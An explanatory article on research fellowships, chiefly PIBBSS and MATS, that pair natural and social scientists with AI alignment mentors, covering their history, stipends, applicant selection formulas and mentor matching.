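# Fellowships that pair natural and social scientists with AI alignment mentors

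## What these fellowships are and why they exist

Several research fellowships bring scientists and scholars from other fields into AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their designers and users intend. Each program lasts about three months, pays a stipend and pairs each fellow with an experienced alignment researcher, who supervises one project. Matthew Clarke had spent more than ten years building computer models of how cancers grow and resist treatment when he joined one of these programs, the PIBBSS Fellowship, in June 2024. The resulting paper, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, showed that some of the features researchers extract from language models switch on together in clusters, when ideally each would be independent of the rest.

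Computational biology has much in common with interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Researchers in both fields start with many interacting parts and try to find which ones account for a given behavior. Matthew Clarke has worked in both. According to his personal website, *Matthew A. Clarke*, he trained in physics at Cambridge, took a doctorate there in computational biology and then worked at University College London's Cancer Institute. He collected data on which molecules in a cell act on which others, built a network model from the data, and searched the model for combinations of drugs. On the funding site Manifund, he describes his work as applying his experience with genetic networks to neural ones.

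A researcher admitted to such a program is called a fellow (MATS, the larger of the two main programs, used to say "scholar"). The mentor is the alignment researcher who supervises the project and often supplies its question. Clarke's mentor was Joseph Bloom. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he holds a double degree in computational biology and statistics, went through MATS himself, and now heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Not every fellow can expect a mentor who knows something of both biology and alignment. Clarke is also a hand-picked example, since the organizers' *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* lists twelve fellows and includes him among the six it singles out for their results. He has kept his ties with biology, and his website still lists a visiting position in his old cancer laboratory alongside the fellowship.

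### The difficulty the programs address

Established ecologists and economists who take an interest in alignment can rarely find an open question stated in terms they can work with. The field is hard to learn from outside computer science, and universities and journals in other disciplines give researchers little reason to try. Advice is also scarce. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that newcomers found conceptual alignment work hard to enter and that what mentorship existed was concentrated in a few established research directions. Conjecture set up its own incubator in response.

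One sample project from the launch of PIBBSS, credited to the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, is an example of what a workable question might look like. In ecosystems with plenty of energy, such as tropical rainforests, many species get it in fairly simple, specialized ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them show more general intelligence in finding food. Alignment researchers had been debating for some years whether advanced AI would arrive as general-purpose agents or as an ecosystem of specialized services. The aim of the project was to find out whether the pattern holds in deserts, mountains and seas, and whether existing models of energy flow and metabolism can account for it. It would also examine whether those models could help explain how economic incentives and the supply of computing power would affect the balance between specialized AI services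 and general agents.

An ecologist could start on the first two parts right away. The third needs someone who knows the AI debate, and the analogy is most likely to fail there, because natural selection shapes species while companies decide which AI systems to build. A mentor can bring a question like this or help the fellow develop one. Either way, someone then has to narrow it to what one person can answer in three months, a step called scoping.

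How much a newcomer has to learn also depends on the kind of alignment research. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agents, goals and optimization are, and a philosopher or mathematician may already have most of the tools for it. Prosaic alignment, which is research on systems built with current machine-learning methods, requires more technical background. After their first summer, the PIBBSS organizers concluded that they had not taught enough of that background.

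### The founding argument for PIBBSS

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the name summarizes most of the case for the fellowship. Brains, evolving populations, languages, markets and institutions all adapt, learn, withstand shocks and behave as if they had goals. Natural and social scientists have long studied these systems, and some of what they know may carry over to AI. The organizers call this an "epistemic bet". *Apply to the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, their 2024 call, describes it as a bet that parallels between natural and artificial systems can help people "understand key aspects of the alignment problem".

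Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ, who founded the program, wanted such parallels in 2021 because alignment was then largely about machines that nobody had built. Researchers mostly could not measure these machines or experiment on them. A zoologist who wonders about life on other planets is in a similar position. Arik Kershenbaum, whose book on that subject served as an illustration when the fellowship launched, reasons from the animals he can observe and from the constraints that natural selection places on any living thing. He argues that selection constrains behavior much more tightly than appearance, so a biologist can say more about how aliens would behave than about how they would look. The founders hoped that intelligent behavior in general obeys constraints of this kind, and that someone could find them in existing systems.

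Alignment researchers were already borrowing ideas from other fields. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had used human evolution to explain how a training process can go wrong. Evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who pursue many other things, and training might likewise produce a model with goals other than those it was trained for. Steve Byrnes drew on neuroscience and Andrew Critch on sociology.

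These researchers mostly lacked time. To use an analogy well, somebody has to know both the other field and alignment in detail, see which ideas the two might share, check that the comparison is close enough to be informative, and work out where it fails. Ammann calls this work epistemic translation. Byrnes more or less taught himself neuroscience to do it, but few people have time for that, and the experts who already had the knowledge had no particular reason to look at alignment. The fellowship was meant to split the work between a fellow who knew the source field and a mentor who knew alignment, with a stipend to fund a summer in which they could find out whether the two fields fitted together.

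One part of this case is weaker now that researchers can experiment directly on capable AI systems, because analogy is no longer the main substitute for evidence. Clarke's project, for example, relied on experiments with two existing language models. His habits of analysis had to work on both tumors and language models, but the two did not have to be alike. The program has also shifted toward existing systems. The *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* reports more projects on present-day machine learning than in the previous year. The weaker claim, that people trained in other sciences have useful methods and notice different things, is unaffected by this change and is probably the easier of the two to defend.

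The organizers themselves raised three objections to their approach. New analogies might be shallow, and therefore useless or even confusing. Their example was a family of forecasts that compared computers with biology to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked these forecasts. It is also hard to tell a deep analogy from a shallow one without weeks of work. Finally, collaboration across fields might fail because of misunderstandings.

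The organizers' main safeguard was to let alignment researchers propose the projects. An idea went ahead only if one of these researchers was keen enough to spend a summer supervising it. The expert from the other field would then expose any superficial comparisons. The organizers also expected most attempts to fail, and thought a small fraction of successes would justify the whole effort. After the first summer they repeated the warning that researchers must stay alert to "disanalogies", the ways in which natural systems and AI designs differ, and that work across disciplines has no value for its own sake. These precautions are sensible, but a mentor's enthusiasm is a rough test of an idea. It will tend to favor questions that alignment researchers already find interesting, even though the program is meant to bring in what they have overlooked.

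### The two main programs

The PIBBSS Fellowship is for researchers from other fields. It looks for people with a doctorate or comparable research experience and expects their projects to draw on what they already know. MATS aims more broadly to train more people for AI safety work, whatever their background. It accepts applicants with no experience in AI safety and, for some technical work, none in machine learning. A biologist or lawyer can get in, but many of the other fellows will be programmers.

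The programs also organize their work differently. MATS has broad tracks, such as theory, biosecurity, or policy and governance, each divided into streams. A stream consists of a mentor or mentoring team, their fellows, and a research agenda, so fellows usually join an existing agenda. The Alignment Research Center, for instance, wants people with a strong mathematical background to join its stream and help explain the behavior of neural networks. MATS also employs research managers, who help fellows plan and finish their work without directing its content.

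| | PIBBSS Fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Latest cohort or call | November 2026 to February 2027 | January 19 to April 10, 2027 |
| Place | Cape Town | Mainly Berkeley and London |
| Length | About three months | 12 weeks; some fellows get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months |
| Size | About 20 fellows | 120 fellows in Summer 2026 |
| Stipend | $3,000 a month | $6,400 a month |
| Other support | Accommodation, workday meals, a return flight | Housing, meals, travel, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks and $8,000 in others |

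Both programs expect full-time work, although MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments work 20 hours a week. The PIBBSS stipend has varied with location. It was $3,000 a month in the first year, and $4,000 a month plus help with housing for the London cohort of summer 2026. MATS pays more than twice the Cape Town rate. The gap could matter to someone who has a family or would have to leave a salaried job, though nobody seems to have measured whether it affects who applies.

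### From 2021 to the Cape Town cohort

MATS began in late 2021 as ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. PIBBSS followed almost immediately, with a founding announcement dated December 18, 2021, according to *PIBBSS*, GreaterWrong's index of posts about the program. In the first call for applicants, Nora Ammann listed ten fields, including ecology, linguistics, legal theory and statistical mechanics. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's future, funded the program. Existential-risk groups in Switzerland and at Stanford helped organize it with a research center at Charles University in Prague.

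Twenty fellows took part in the summer of 2022. They could work remotely or from a shared office in Prague, and they met at two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague. A second cohort followed in 2023. In 2024 the organizers hired a program director and moved the fellowship to LISA, a London office that houses many AI safety researchers. Fellows liked the office. Money was short, so the organizers dropped the closing retreat, which they later decided had been more valuable than they had realized.

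The organization was also growing beyond its summer program. In January 2024 it took on its first research affiliates, who work with it full-time for longer than a fellowship. *New Executive Team and Board PIBBSS* reports that two people took over its management later that year, one of whom had run its operations for about two years. The next call for applications, *Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, still put researchers of natural and social systems first but also invited mathematicians, philosophers and engineers.

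MATS grew much faster. It had about 90 fellows in its summer 2024 cohort and became an independent nonprofit around the same time. Its summer 2026 program, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, was its largest up to then. PIBBSS, which was built specifically for outsiders, still has cohorts of around 20 people or fewer, about a sixth the size of the more general MATS program.

Between the calls for the 2025 and 2026 fellowships, the organization behind PIBBSS changed its name to Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). The fellowship kept the old name, so current announcements use PrincInt for the organization and PIBBSS for the program. The new name drops the reference to biological and social systems, which no longer covered everything the organization did. In early 2026, for example, it was recruiting for two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, held jointly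 with the Fields Institute.

In 2026 PrincInt ran two fellowships in one year for the first time. The London cohort met in the summer, and the Cape Town cohort, the first in the Southern Hemisphere, was scheduled to run from November to February 2027. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes an earlier fellowship in Cape Town, which AI Safety South Africa led using the PIBBSS method, with PrincInt as a partner. MATS closed applications for its Winter 2027 program on September 6, 2026, and its fellows start on January 19.

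## How fellows are recruited and selected

Applicants to the PIBBSS Fellowship do not need a project in mind, so an ecologist who cares about AI safety can apply on the strength of her work in ecology before she has a specific AI safety question. Applicants to the Cape Town cohort had until July 20, 2026 to send a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and, if they wished, samples of their work. Three rounds of interviews follow, in which candidates discuss their research interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor (PIBBSS, 2026). Final decisions come by mid-September.

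Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, helped to fund PIBBSS in September 2024. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) urged the organizers to publish their selection process and ask for feedback on it. Clem von Stengel, who had led that summer's fellowship, replied that this was important and that PIBBSS did not do it very well. One of the organization's new heads then described the process. Board members, alumni, mentors and other people who know the program first read the CVs and letters. Candidates who pass this stage do trial work, including writing a research proposal, before the interviews and the search for a mentor. The readers had raised their standard as the number of applications grew, so the number of people passing the first stage had stayed the same for two years.

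Another of the new leaders added that PIBBSS designs the fellowship for "higher variance" than its longer research posts. This means it accepts more risk of failure for the chance of an unusual success. A committee selects candidates, but the mentors make the final decision, so a candidate can impress the whole committee and still not get in.

The first summer also changed whom the organizers look for. Fellows who had done little research found the program harder and needed more structure, so PIBBSS became less willing to take people without graduate-level experience. It also decided to examine applicants' other obligations more closely. Some fellows had universities or employers to satisfy, which could cut into their time and influence what they worked on. The organizers suspected that academic habits led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have shared their ideas sooner. These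 two lessons conflict, since a postdoc has more research experience than a first-year student but also more need to publish. The later cohorts suggest that PIBBSS gave priority to experience.

### The first three cohorts

The organizers gave approximate numbers for the backgrounds of the 20 fellows who came in 2022.

| Background | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Formal philosophy, philosophy of science | 5 |
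| Physics, biophysics, complex systems, network theory | 4 |
| Neuroscience, computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Evolutionary biology, genomics, other biology | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

Twelve of the 20 fellows came from the natural sciences, counting the brain scientists, and three came from the social sciences. The list has no category for law or political theory. Before that summer, the organizers were unsure whether they could attract strong candidates from outside computer science, and this cohort made them more confident.

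The 18 fellows of 2023 had on average about three more years of research experience than their predecessors. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the program that summer, describe the typical fellow as a postdoc or late-stage doctoral student. Seniority rose again in 2024, when the cohort shrank to twelve, though PIBBSS doesn't say by how much. The twelve included an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and a journalist, Shaun Raviv, who spent the summer studying AI safety in order to write about it.

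The organizers credit the rise in seniority with more sophisticated and complete research. They may well be right, but the 2024 fellows also had a shared office for all three months, while the 2023 cohort had one for only six weeks, so the effects of seniority and office time are hard to separate.

The program had begun to admit a few people with a background in machine learning. In the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann endorsed a share of roughly 10 to 15 percent, or one or two people in a cohort of twelve. She thought they did useful work and improved the group for everyone else. She would start to worry that the fellowship was losing its character if the share rose above 20 percent, especially since MATS already served such researchers.

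### The gap in law, politics and institutions

After the first summer, the organizers rated their outreach based on who had applied. They thought they had done well with philosophy, brain science, and physics and complex systems, and "okay but not great" with biology and computational social science. They judged that they had done poorly with the theoretical social sciences, in which they included legal and political theory, institutional economics, political economy and analytical sociology, and they regarded this as a missed opportunity. Because the ratings were based on applications, the shortage arose before selection began. The cohort did include two economists, but this is consistent with the ratings because the shortage was of economists who study institutions.

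The same imbalance showed in 2023, when most projects dealt with natural systems. Nora and Dusan still believed that social systems had lessons to offer. They attributed the imbalance to PIBBSS having gained more traction with people and communities in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. At least one project was a clear exception, Gabriel Weil's work on tort law as a way to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. In 2024 none of the twelve projects was about law, government or economic institutions. The closest was probably Aron Vallinder's study of how cooperation evolves among language models. The organizers said afterwards that they wanted a better balance of research directions.

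A few causes of the difference in traction between fields seem plausible. PIBBSS posts its calls on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which many alignment researchers read but most law professors presumably do not. Alumni and mentors help read the applications, and people tend to tell their colleagues about a program they liked, so a field with several alumni has an advantage over a field with none. A political theorist may also find little to work on that fits the mentors' interests. The organizers have not published anything showing how much each cause matters.

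It is also unclear whether the gap has closed since. PrincInt's summer 2026 call named economics and political theory among its fields, and the Cape Town call added media studies and "the humanities more broadly". But these calls only show which fields were invited, and PIBBSS had also hoped for economists and legal and political theorists in 2022. By mid-2026 the fellowship had more than 73 alumni, 50 of them from the first three cohorts. There seems to be no public breakdown by discipline for the rest.

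In summer 2026 PrincInt and Iliad helped to run a separate fellowship in technical alignment, which grew out of their joint pilot, according to Iliad's *Announcement*. This could change the mix of fellows at PIBBSS, which will have more room for people from other fields if mathematicians go to the separate fellowship.

Lawyers and political scientists can also choose fellowships designed with them in mind. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* invites early-career applicants and experienced researchers and policy professionals from adjacent fields, and lets them pick their own project. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* reports that some fellows that year tried new subjects while others extended earlier work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lists among its *2025 AI Policy Fellows* a man with a master's degree in international political economy, which is close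 to one of the fields PIBBSS had trouble reaching. His biography also lists a summer fellowship at GovAI. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include a former senior US Army official who had represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations.

The most direct competitor for academics is probably a new fellowship from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco. It first ran from June to August 2026, for scholars of economics, law and international relations. CAIS asked for a writing sample and a short research proposal but required no earlier research on AI. Fellows set their own direction, and a journal article was one acceptable result. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* puts full professors first in its eligibility rules, and a media-law website at the University of North Carolina included the notice in its job listings.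 A law professor who had never heard of AI alignment could find it there and spend the summer on work that counts toward promotion.

It is unclear whether these programs take the people PIBBSS is missing. Nobody has published figures on who applied to both kinds, and a fellowship that began in 2026 cannot explain a shortage that PIBBSS noticed in 2022. The work also differs. A governance fellow might study how courts should treat AI companies, whereas PIBBSS wants to know what courts and markets can teach researchers about intelligent behavior, and many legal scholars would find only one of these appealing. A person's field doesn't reliably predict which kind of program they join, either. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from the AI safety fellowship ERA, lists a doctoral student in applied physics who models the collective behavior of ants, cells and centipedes. He would have suited PIBBSS very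 well, but his ERA project was on safety frameworks for AI firms.

### How MATS selects

MATS starts with a general application. For Winter 2027, applicants described their background, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words, gave contact details for two referees and, in some tracks, wrote up to three more answers. They also took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. In the Empirical track, applicants who passed this stage took one or two standard assessments of their research judgment and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours, before they could apply to any stream. In the other six tracks, applicants who passed could choose streams immediately.

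Mentors read the applications to their streams in October and early November, often adding their own interviews and tests, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants ranked the streams, and MATS combined the two sets of rankings to decide on offers.

Mentors used to be involved in selection much earlier. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who interviewed with twelve of the 40 mentors and received offers from five, both unusually high numbers, and then went elsewhere. MATS judged applicants to the following cohort mainly on their answers to mentors' questions and their previous relevant research. Under that system, a biologist with an odd but promising background needed to persuade only one mentor, whereas in the Empirical track she now has to pass the central tests before a mentor reads her application.

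MATS describes machine-learning experience as "helpful but not required" and reports that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies, but it does not give numbers. The AI company Anthropic does not ask applicants to its own fellowship for a doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning, and it mentions past fellows from physics, mathematics and other quantitative fields. Both statements are more encouraging for physicists than for anthropologists.

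The rest of what MATS tells applicants qualifies the promise. It selects about 4 to 7 percent of them. It says that the strongest candidates have a record of research or skill relevant to their chosen stream, and that applicants should already be familiar with the main accounts of AI risk. It suggests that people first improve their machine-learning engineering or join another program, such as PIBBSS. PIBBSS gave its first fellows a six-week reading group on AI risk after admitting them, so it taught newcomers some of what MATS expects applicants to know already.

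The relevant skills vary greatly between streams. In summer 2026, MATS had a stream on keeping untrusted AI systems under control that suited people with solid Python skills. For another stream, in agent foundations, fit was described as roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, a formula that includes neither machine learning nor programming. A philosopher with almost no mathematics could still be acceptable, but would probably struggle with proofs. For many applicants from outside the field, choosing the right stream may therefore matter more than learning to code.

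### What a distant background may cost

An unsigned analysis from May 2026 puts a number on relevance. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS gave applicants to the Empirical track in summer 2026 a score made up as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's experience bore directly on the chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, or 17.5 percent of the total score.

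The analysis appears on a website other than MATS's, and MATS mentions neither the formula nor the multipliers in its advice to applicants. Some of the analysis's other figures agree with what MATS has published. Its overview gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer, a rate of 5.5 percent. This agreement makes the analysis more believable but doesn't confirm the multipliers, which are safer to treat as an illustration of how a preference for relevant experience might work.

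If these figures are accurate, the discount is large. A scientist from a distant field who gets 5 for research skills would have that score reduced to 3.0. That is less than the 3.4 for someone from an adjacent field who scored 4, and the same as for someone with directly relevant experience who scored 3. The distant scientist's final score would be a full point lower than that of an equally skilled insider. She would have to score almost three points higher on technical execution to make up the difference through that part alone, assuming that all the parts use the same scale.

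The unnamed analyst tested the multipliers on 480 applicants who had reached the final stage. At least one stream had ranked 65 of them. The existing formula scored a ranked applicant above an unranked one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Other multipliers improved on this by less than one percentage point, and the analyst concluded that the current ones were essentially optimal.

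That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The analyst tried values for distant experience only up to 0.7 and so never tested removing the discount. With only 65 ranked applicants, the 67 percent figure is uncertain by about seven points in either direction. Applicants also needed a good score to reach the final stage, so the data mostly leave out scientists the discount had already excluded.

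A larger problem is that the test predicts whom mentors will rank, not who will do good research. If mentors prefer people with familiar backgrounds, a formula that gives lower scores to people with unfamiliar ones will predict their choices well, even if those people would have done excellent work. In the same analysis, results on a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well across three cohorts but had almost no correlation with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. This is partly to be expected, because people who did badly on the coding test were less likely to get in and receive a rating. Even so, everything in the applications together explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

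Among the finalists, mathematics scores helped predict whom mentors ranked, but machine-learning engineering scores did not. This fits MATS's statement that machine-learning engineering experience is not required, though the finalists had reached that stage partly on their engineering scores. The analysis appeared before mentors had rated any of the summer 2026 fellows, so it could not compare the work of fellows from distant backgrounds with that of the others.

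## How mentors are chosen and matched with fellows

A fellow's work over the three months depends largely on the mentor, whose knowledge limits the questions the pair can take on. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort, 38 percent of fellows considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program. MATS was then planning an advisory board to help choose mentors, and it later published a detailed account of how it went from the board's first ratings to a cohort.

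### The MATS "chain of trust"

MATS calls its method a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisors, the advisors' ratings largely determine who becomes a mentor, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. The staff oversee every step, but they are not experts in every branch of AI safety and rely on people who are. MATS published the method so that funders could decide whether to trust the results without seeing what advisors wrote about individual candidates.

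For the Winter 2024–25 MATS program, 87 people applied to be mentors. They described their field, their research and mentoring experience, and the projects they might supervise. They also estimated how many fellows they would take, for a total of about 223. That was almost three times the 80 places MATS expected to have.

The staff listed about 100 possible advisors, cut the list to about 30 and invited everyone still on it. Twelve were available. They came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI developers, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several areas. Six worked on interpretability, and six worked on control (preventing harm from an AI system that may be untrustworthy) or on attacking systems to find their weaknesses. Four worked on AI governance or policy, and only one worked on agent foundations.

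Advisors concentrated on the mentor applicants whose research they knew. They could give each applicant a rating from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and written notes. They also stated how confident they were and whether they had a conflict of interest. The median applicant had ratings from four advisors. Only one applicant, who applied late, had fewer than three.

MATS relied mainly on average ratings, adjusting for confidence and conflicts of interest. It generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it thought its panel of advisors might be biased. In neglected areas, it gave special attention to the advisors who specialized in them.

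An average of four ratings is not very precise. If one advisor gives an applicant 8 instead of 6, an average of 6.5 becomes 7, and the applicant goes from a possible choice to an almost certain one. The cut-offs also depended partly on how many fellows MATS wanted, so some rejected applicants might have got in if there had been more places.

MATS then used advisors' recommendations to help decide how many fellows each mentor could have. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from its research managers and former fellows. It made some exceptions, such as accepting one latecomer who was very prominent in the field. When some mentors took fewer fellows than they were allowed, staff offered the unused places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list. The cohort still ended up three short, with 77 fellows.

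| Track, Winter 2024–25 | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |

The first column adds up to 86, one less than the total MATS gives. Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, at 29 percent, compared with about 60 percent in the first two tracks. The agency track covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and research on how AI could learn human values. Philosophers, economists and lawyers would probably have found the most to do in the agency and governance tracks, which together had only 18 of the 77 fellows.

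MATS assessed whether a mentor's research was promising and whether they were good at mentoring. Its published criteria do not include experience working with people from other disciplines. This is reasonable for a program that trains AI safety researchers in general, but it means a mentor can receive excellent ratings without knowing how to mentor an ecologist, for example.

### The argument over unnamed advisors

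MATS at first kept the advisors' names private. A reader commenting on its written account objected that figures about the advisors' fields and employers were nearly useless for judging them, because someone may have worked at a leading AI company, or be interested in AI control, and still have poor judgment about research. The reader wanted MATS to name the advisors, which would also make particular people accountable for the choices.

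MATS answered that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that anonymity let advisors rate people more honestly, without fear of reprisals. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, whose integrity depends on a journal's editors, with the MATS team and its main funders in the editors' role. The reader replied that most peer review had historically not been anonymous, and that anonymous review did not have a great record. As a compromise, advisors could choose whether to be named, as reviewers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, already did.

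The reader was right that the figures could not establish trust, because outsiders can't trust the mentors on the advisors' judgment without knowing who the advisors are. MATS has since adopted roughly the compromise the reader suggested. It named ten of the 12 advisors, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Lewis Hammond, and the other two asked to remain anonymous. The ten also advised on the Summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS named five more advisors, including Ben Garfinkel and Caspar Oesterheld.

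People who know the field can now judge the expertise of most of the panel, but they can't check individual decisions because the ratings remain private. MATS also said that it ignored any ratings advisors gave themselves, so advisors could evidently be candidates too. This rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an advisor could still mark down rival candidates. The other advisors' ratings would dilute the effect.

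Competition for mentor positions has increased. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, about 44 percent of mentor applicants for Winter 2024–25, and 27 percent for Winter 2026, when it still used a selection committee. The shares in the table may no longer hold, because MATS has reorganized its work into seven tracks since Winter 2024–25, and there seems to be no equally detailed public breakdown of mentors or advisors for later cohorts.

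### How MATS pairs people by ranking

MATS now makes offers by combining applicants' rankings of streams with mentors' rankings of applicants. Some streams also ask for a research proposal, which lets a mentor who likes an unusual applicant adapt a project to some extent. But the applicant must first find that stream and see a reason to apply.

In the summer 2026 selection, 1,059 people applied to MATS streams and 108 eventually accepted an offer, according to MATS's unsigned analysis, *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Of the 108, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a list.

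These figures suggest that most fellows got something close to what they wanted. But they leave out the roughly nine in ten stream applicants who received no offer, and they don't separate fellows by background. A biologist who ranked an interpretability stream first because no stream suited her better, and was matched with it, would count as a complete success.

The same analysis found that people often ended up with streams they had not marked at the start, and it recommended making that early choice optional. MATS seems to have moved this way, since applicants for Winter 2027 chose streams only after passing the first stage. This probably helps newcomers, who need time to learn what the streams do.

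### How PIBBSS pairs people by interview

During the interviews, PIBBSS helps each candidate develop a project and find a mentor for it, so the project can begin with what the candidate knows. Applicants do not have to choose from a list of streams.

To match fellows with mentors well, organizers need to know what mentors are curious about beyond their current work. In the first year, Nora Ammann and TJ asked the mentors about this and grouped their interests into six clusters. PIBBSS's list includes social and economic coordination, evolutionary selection, and information and goals in autonomous behavior. Organizers can use these clusters to see which mentors an ecologist should talk to, even if no mentor has proposed an ecology project.

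However, one PIBBSS mentor for the summer 2026 cohort, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, required fellows to pick a project from a prepared list and to have already proved original theorems. This made PIBBSS much like a MATS stream for that mentor's fellows.

There were 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022, or about 1.4 fellows per mentor. In 2023 there were 18 fellows and 11 mentors, or about 1.6. Nora and Dusan report that most mentors in 2023 had one fellow, some had two, and a handful of fellows had no mentor, so the higher ratio does not mean that mentors had more people to supervise. If no fellow had more than one mentor, between 13 and 16 fellows had a mentor, which gives 1.2 to 1.5 fellows per mentor.

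MATS had about two fellows per mentor in Winter 2024–25. Fellows were spread unevenly across mentors, and the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one in the previous cohort. By summer 2026 the ratio had fallen to 1.2. However, several mentors can run a stream together, so this ratio is a poor measure of how much attention each fellow received.

Mentors who answered PIBBSS's surveys were mostly satisfied. In 2022, eight of the ten who responded thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six thought it had been better. In PIBBSS's *Retrospective*, eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again, which matters because the program needs mentors with an unusual combination of interests. Four of the 14 mentors in 2022 did not respond, and they may have been less satisfied.

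### Fellows without a mentor

The "handful" of fellows without a mentor in 2023 was probably two to five people, again assuming one mentor each. For these fellows, the PIBBSS organizers had to be excited about the proposed research and have good evidence that the person could work independently. Nora and Dusan later judged that the arrangement had "essentially worked well" and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors.

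The organizers did not publish separate results for these fellows, so this is their impression of a few people they had selected for independence. The fellows also had some help. They could occasionally talk to the organizers and get comments on drafts, and they shared an office with the rest of the cohort for six weeks.

A year earlier PIBBSS had considered running all or part of the fellowship with less mentoring, mainly because mentors were scarce. Staff could help fellows plan their research, fellows could help one another, or PIBBSS could pair them with junior AI researchers. The organizers thought this would be hard to do well.

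MATS has generally refused to take fellows without mentors, reasoning that newcomers who don't learn what experienced researchers know will repeat basic mistakes and become overconfident. It also recognizes the opposite danger, that everyone will adopt their mentor's views.

Too little supervision and too much are both serious dangers for fellows from other fields. A senior ecologist may be excellent at planning research and still choose a question that alignment researchers abandoned years ago, because her experience is in a different subject. But PIBBSS recruits her for ideas that alignment researchers lack, and close supervision might lead her to drop them. A junior mentor who knows the alignment literature but has no agenda to defend might be a good compromise, and would be worth trying because junior researchers are presumably easier to find than senior ones.

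### Too many mentors or too few

PIBBSS wrote in its review of the 2022 fellowship that mentorship was scarce, and a year later it called the problem a bottleneck. MATS later turned away more than half of the 87 people who applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25, and 115 applied for Summer 2025.

Timing may be part of the explanation, because the field grew between 2022 and 2025. More importantly, the two programs were short of different things. MATS was short of funded places. It had requests for about 223 fellows but expected to pay for 80, and it set its cut-offs accordingly.

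The figure of 223 also overstates how many fellows these people could have supervised well. It is the total number of fellows they expected to accept when they applied, including those expected by people the advisors rated poorly. Some accepted mentors later took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS did not fill its last three places even though it had a waiting list.

A MATS mentor can usually start from an existing agenda and look for people who could contribute to it. PIBBSS needs mentors who can frame a question for someone from a distant field, which is a much rarer ability. A PIBBSS mentor may have to listen to an ecologist talk about food webs and notice which part is relevant to alignment. Nobody seems to have counted how many people can do this, either in general or among the would-be mentors MATS rejected.

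One applicant to MATS, who was new to AI and had neither a doctorate nor technical skills, reported wanting to think and write about intelligence until a thesis emerged, while most mentors seemed to want to test specific hypotheses. This is only one person's experience, and mentors have good reasons to prefer a definite hypothesis when a fellow has 12 weeks.

Which of the two shortages is worse probably varies by field. MATS turned down about 17 people who wanted to supervise interpretability, where neuroscientists, physicists and computational biologists can often use their own methods. More money might be enough for these scientists, but for an ecologist or a political theorist it would probably pay for more places on projects that someone else designed.

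### Other ways of making a match

The simplest alternative is to post projects and let people apply. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offered more than 130 projects this way for spring 2026, in AI safety, governance, security and biosecurity. Mentors write the proposals and choose their own fellows, and SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* states that they need not take anyone if nobody fits.

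An outsider can search the list for a word such as "law" to quickly see whether a mentor wants her skills. Demand varies widely between projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in fall 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Thirteen percent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten.

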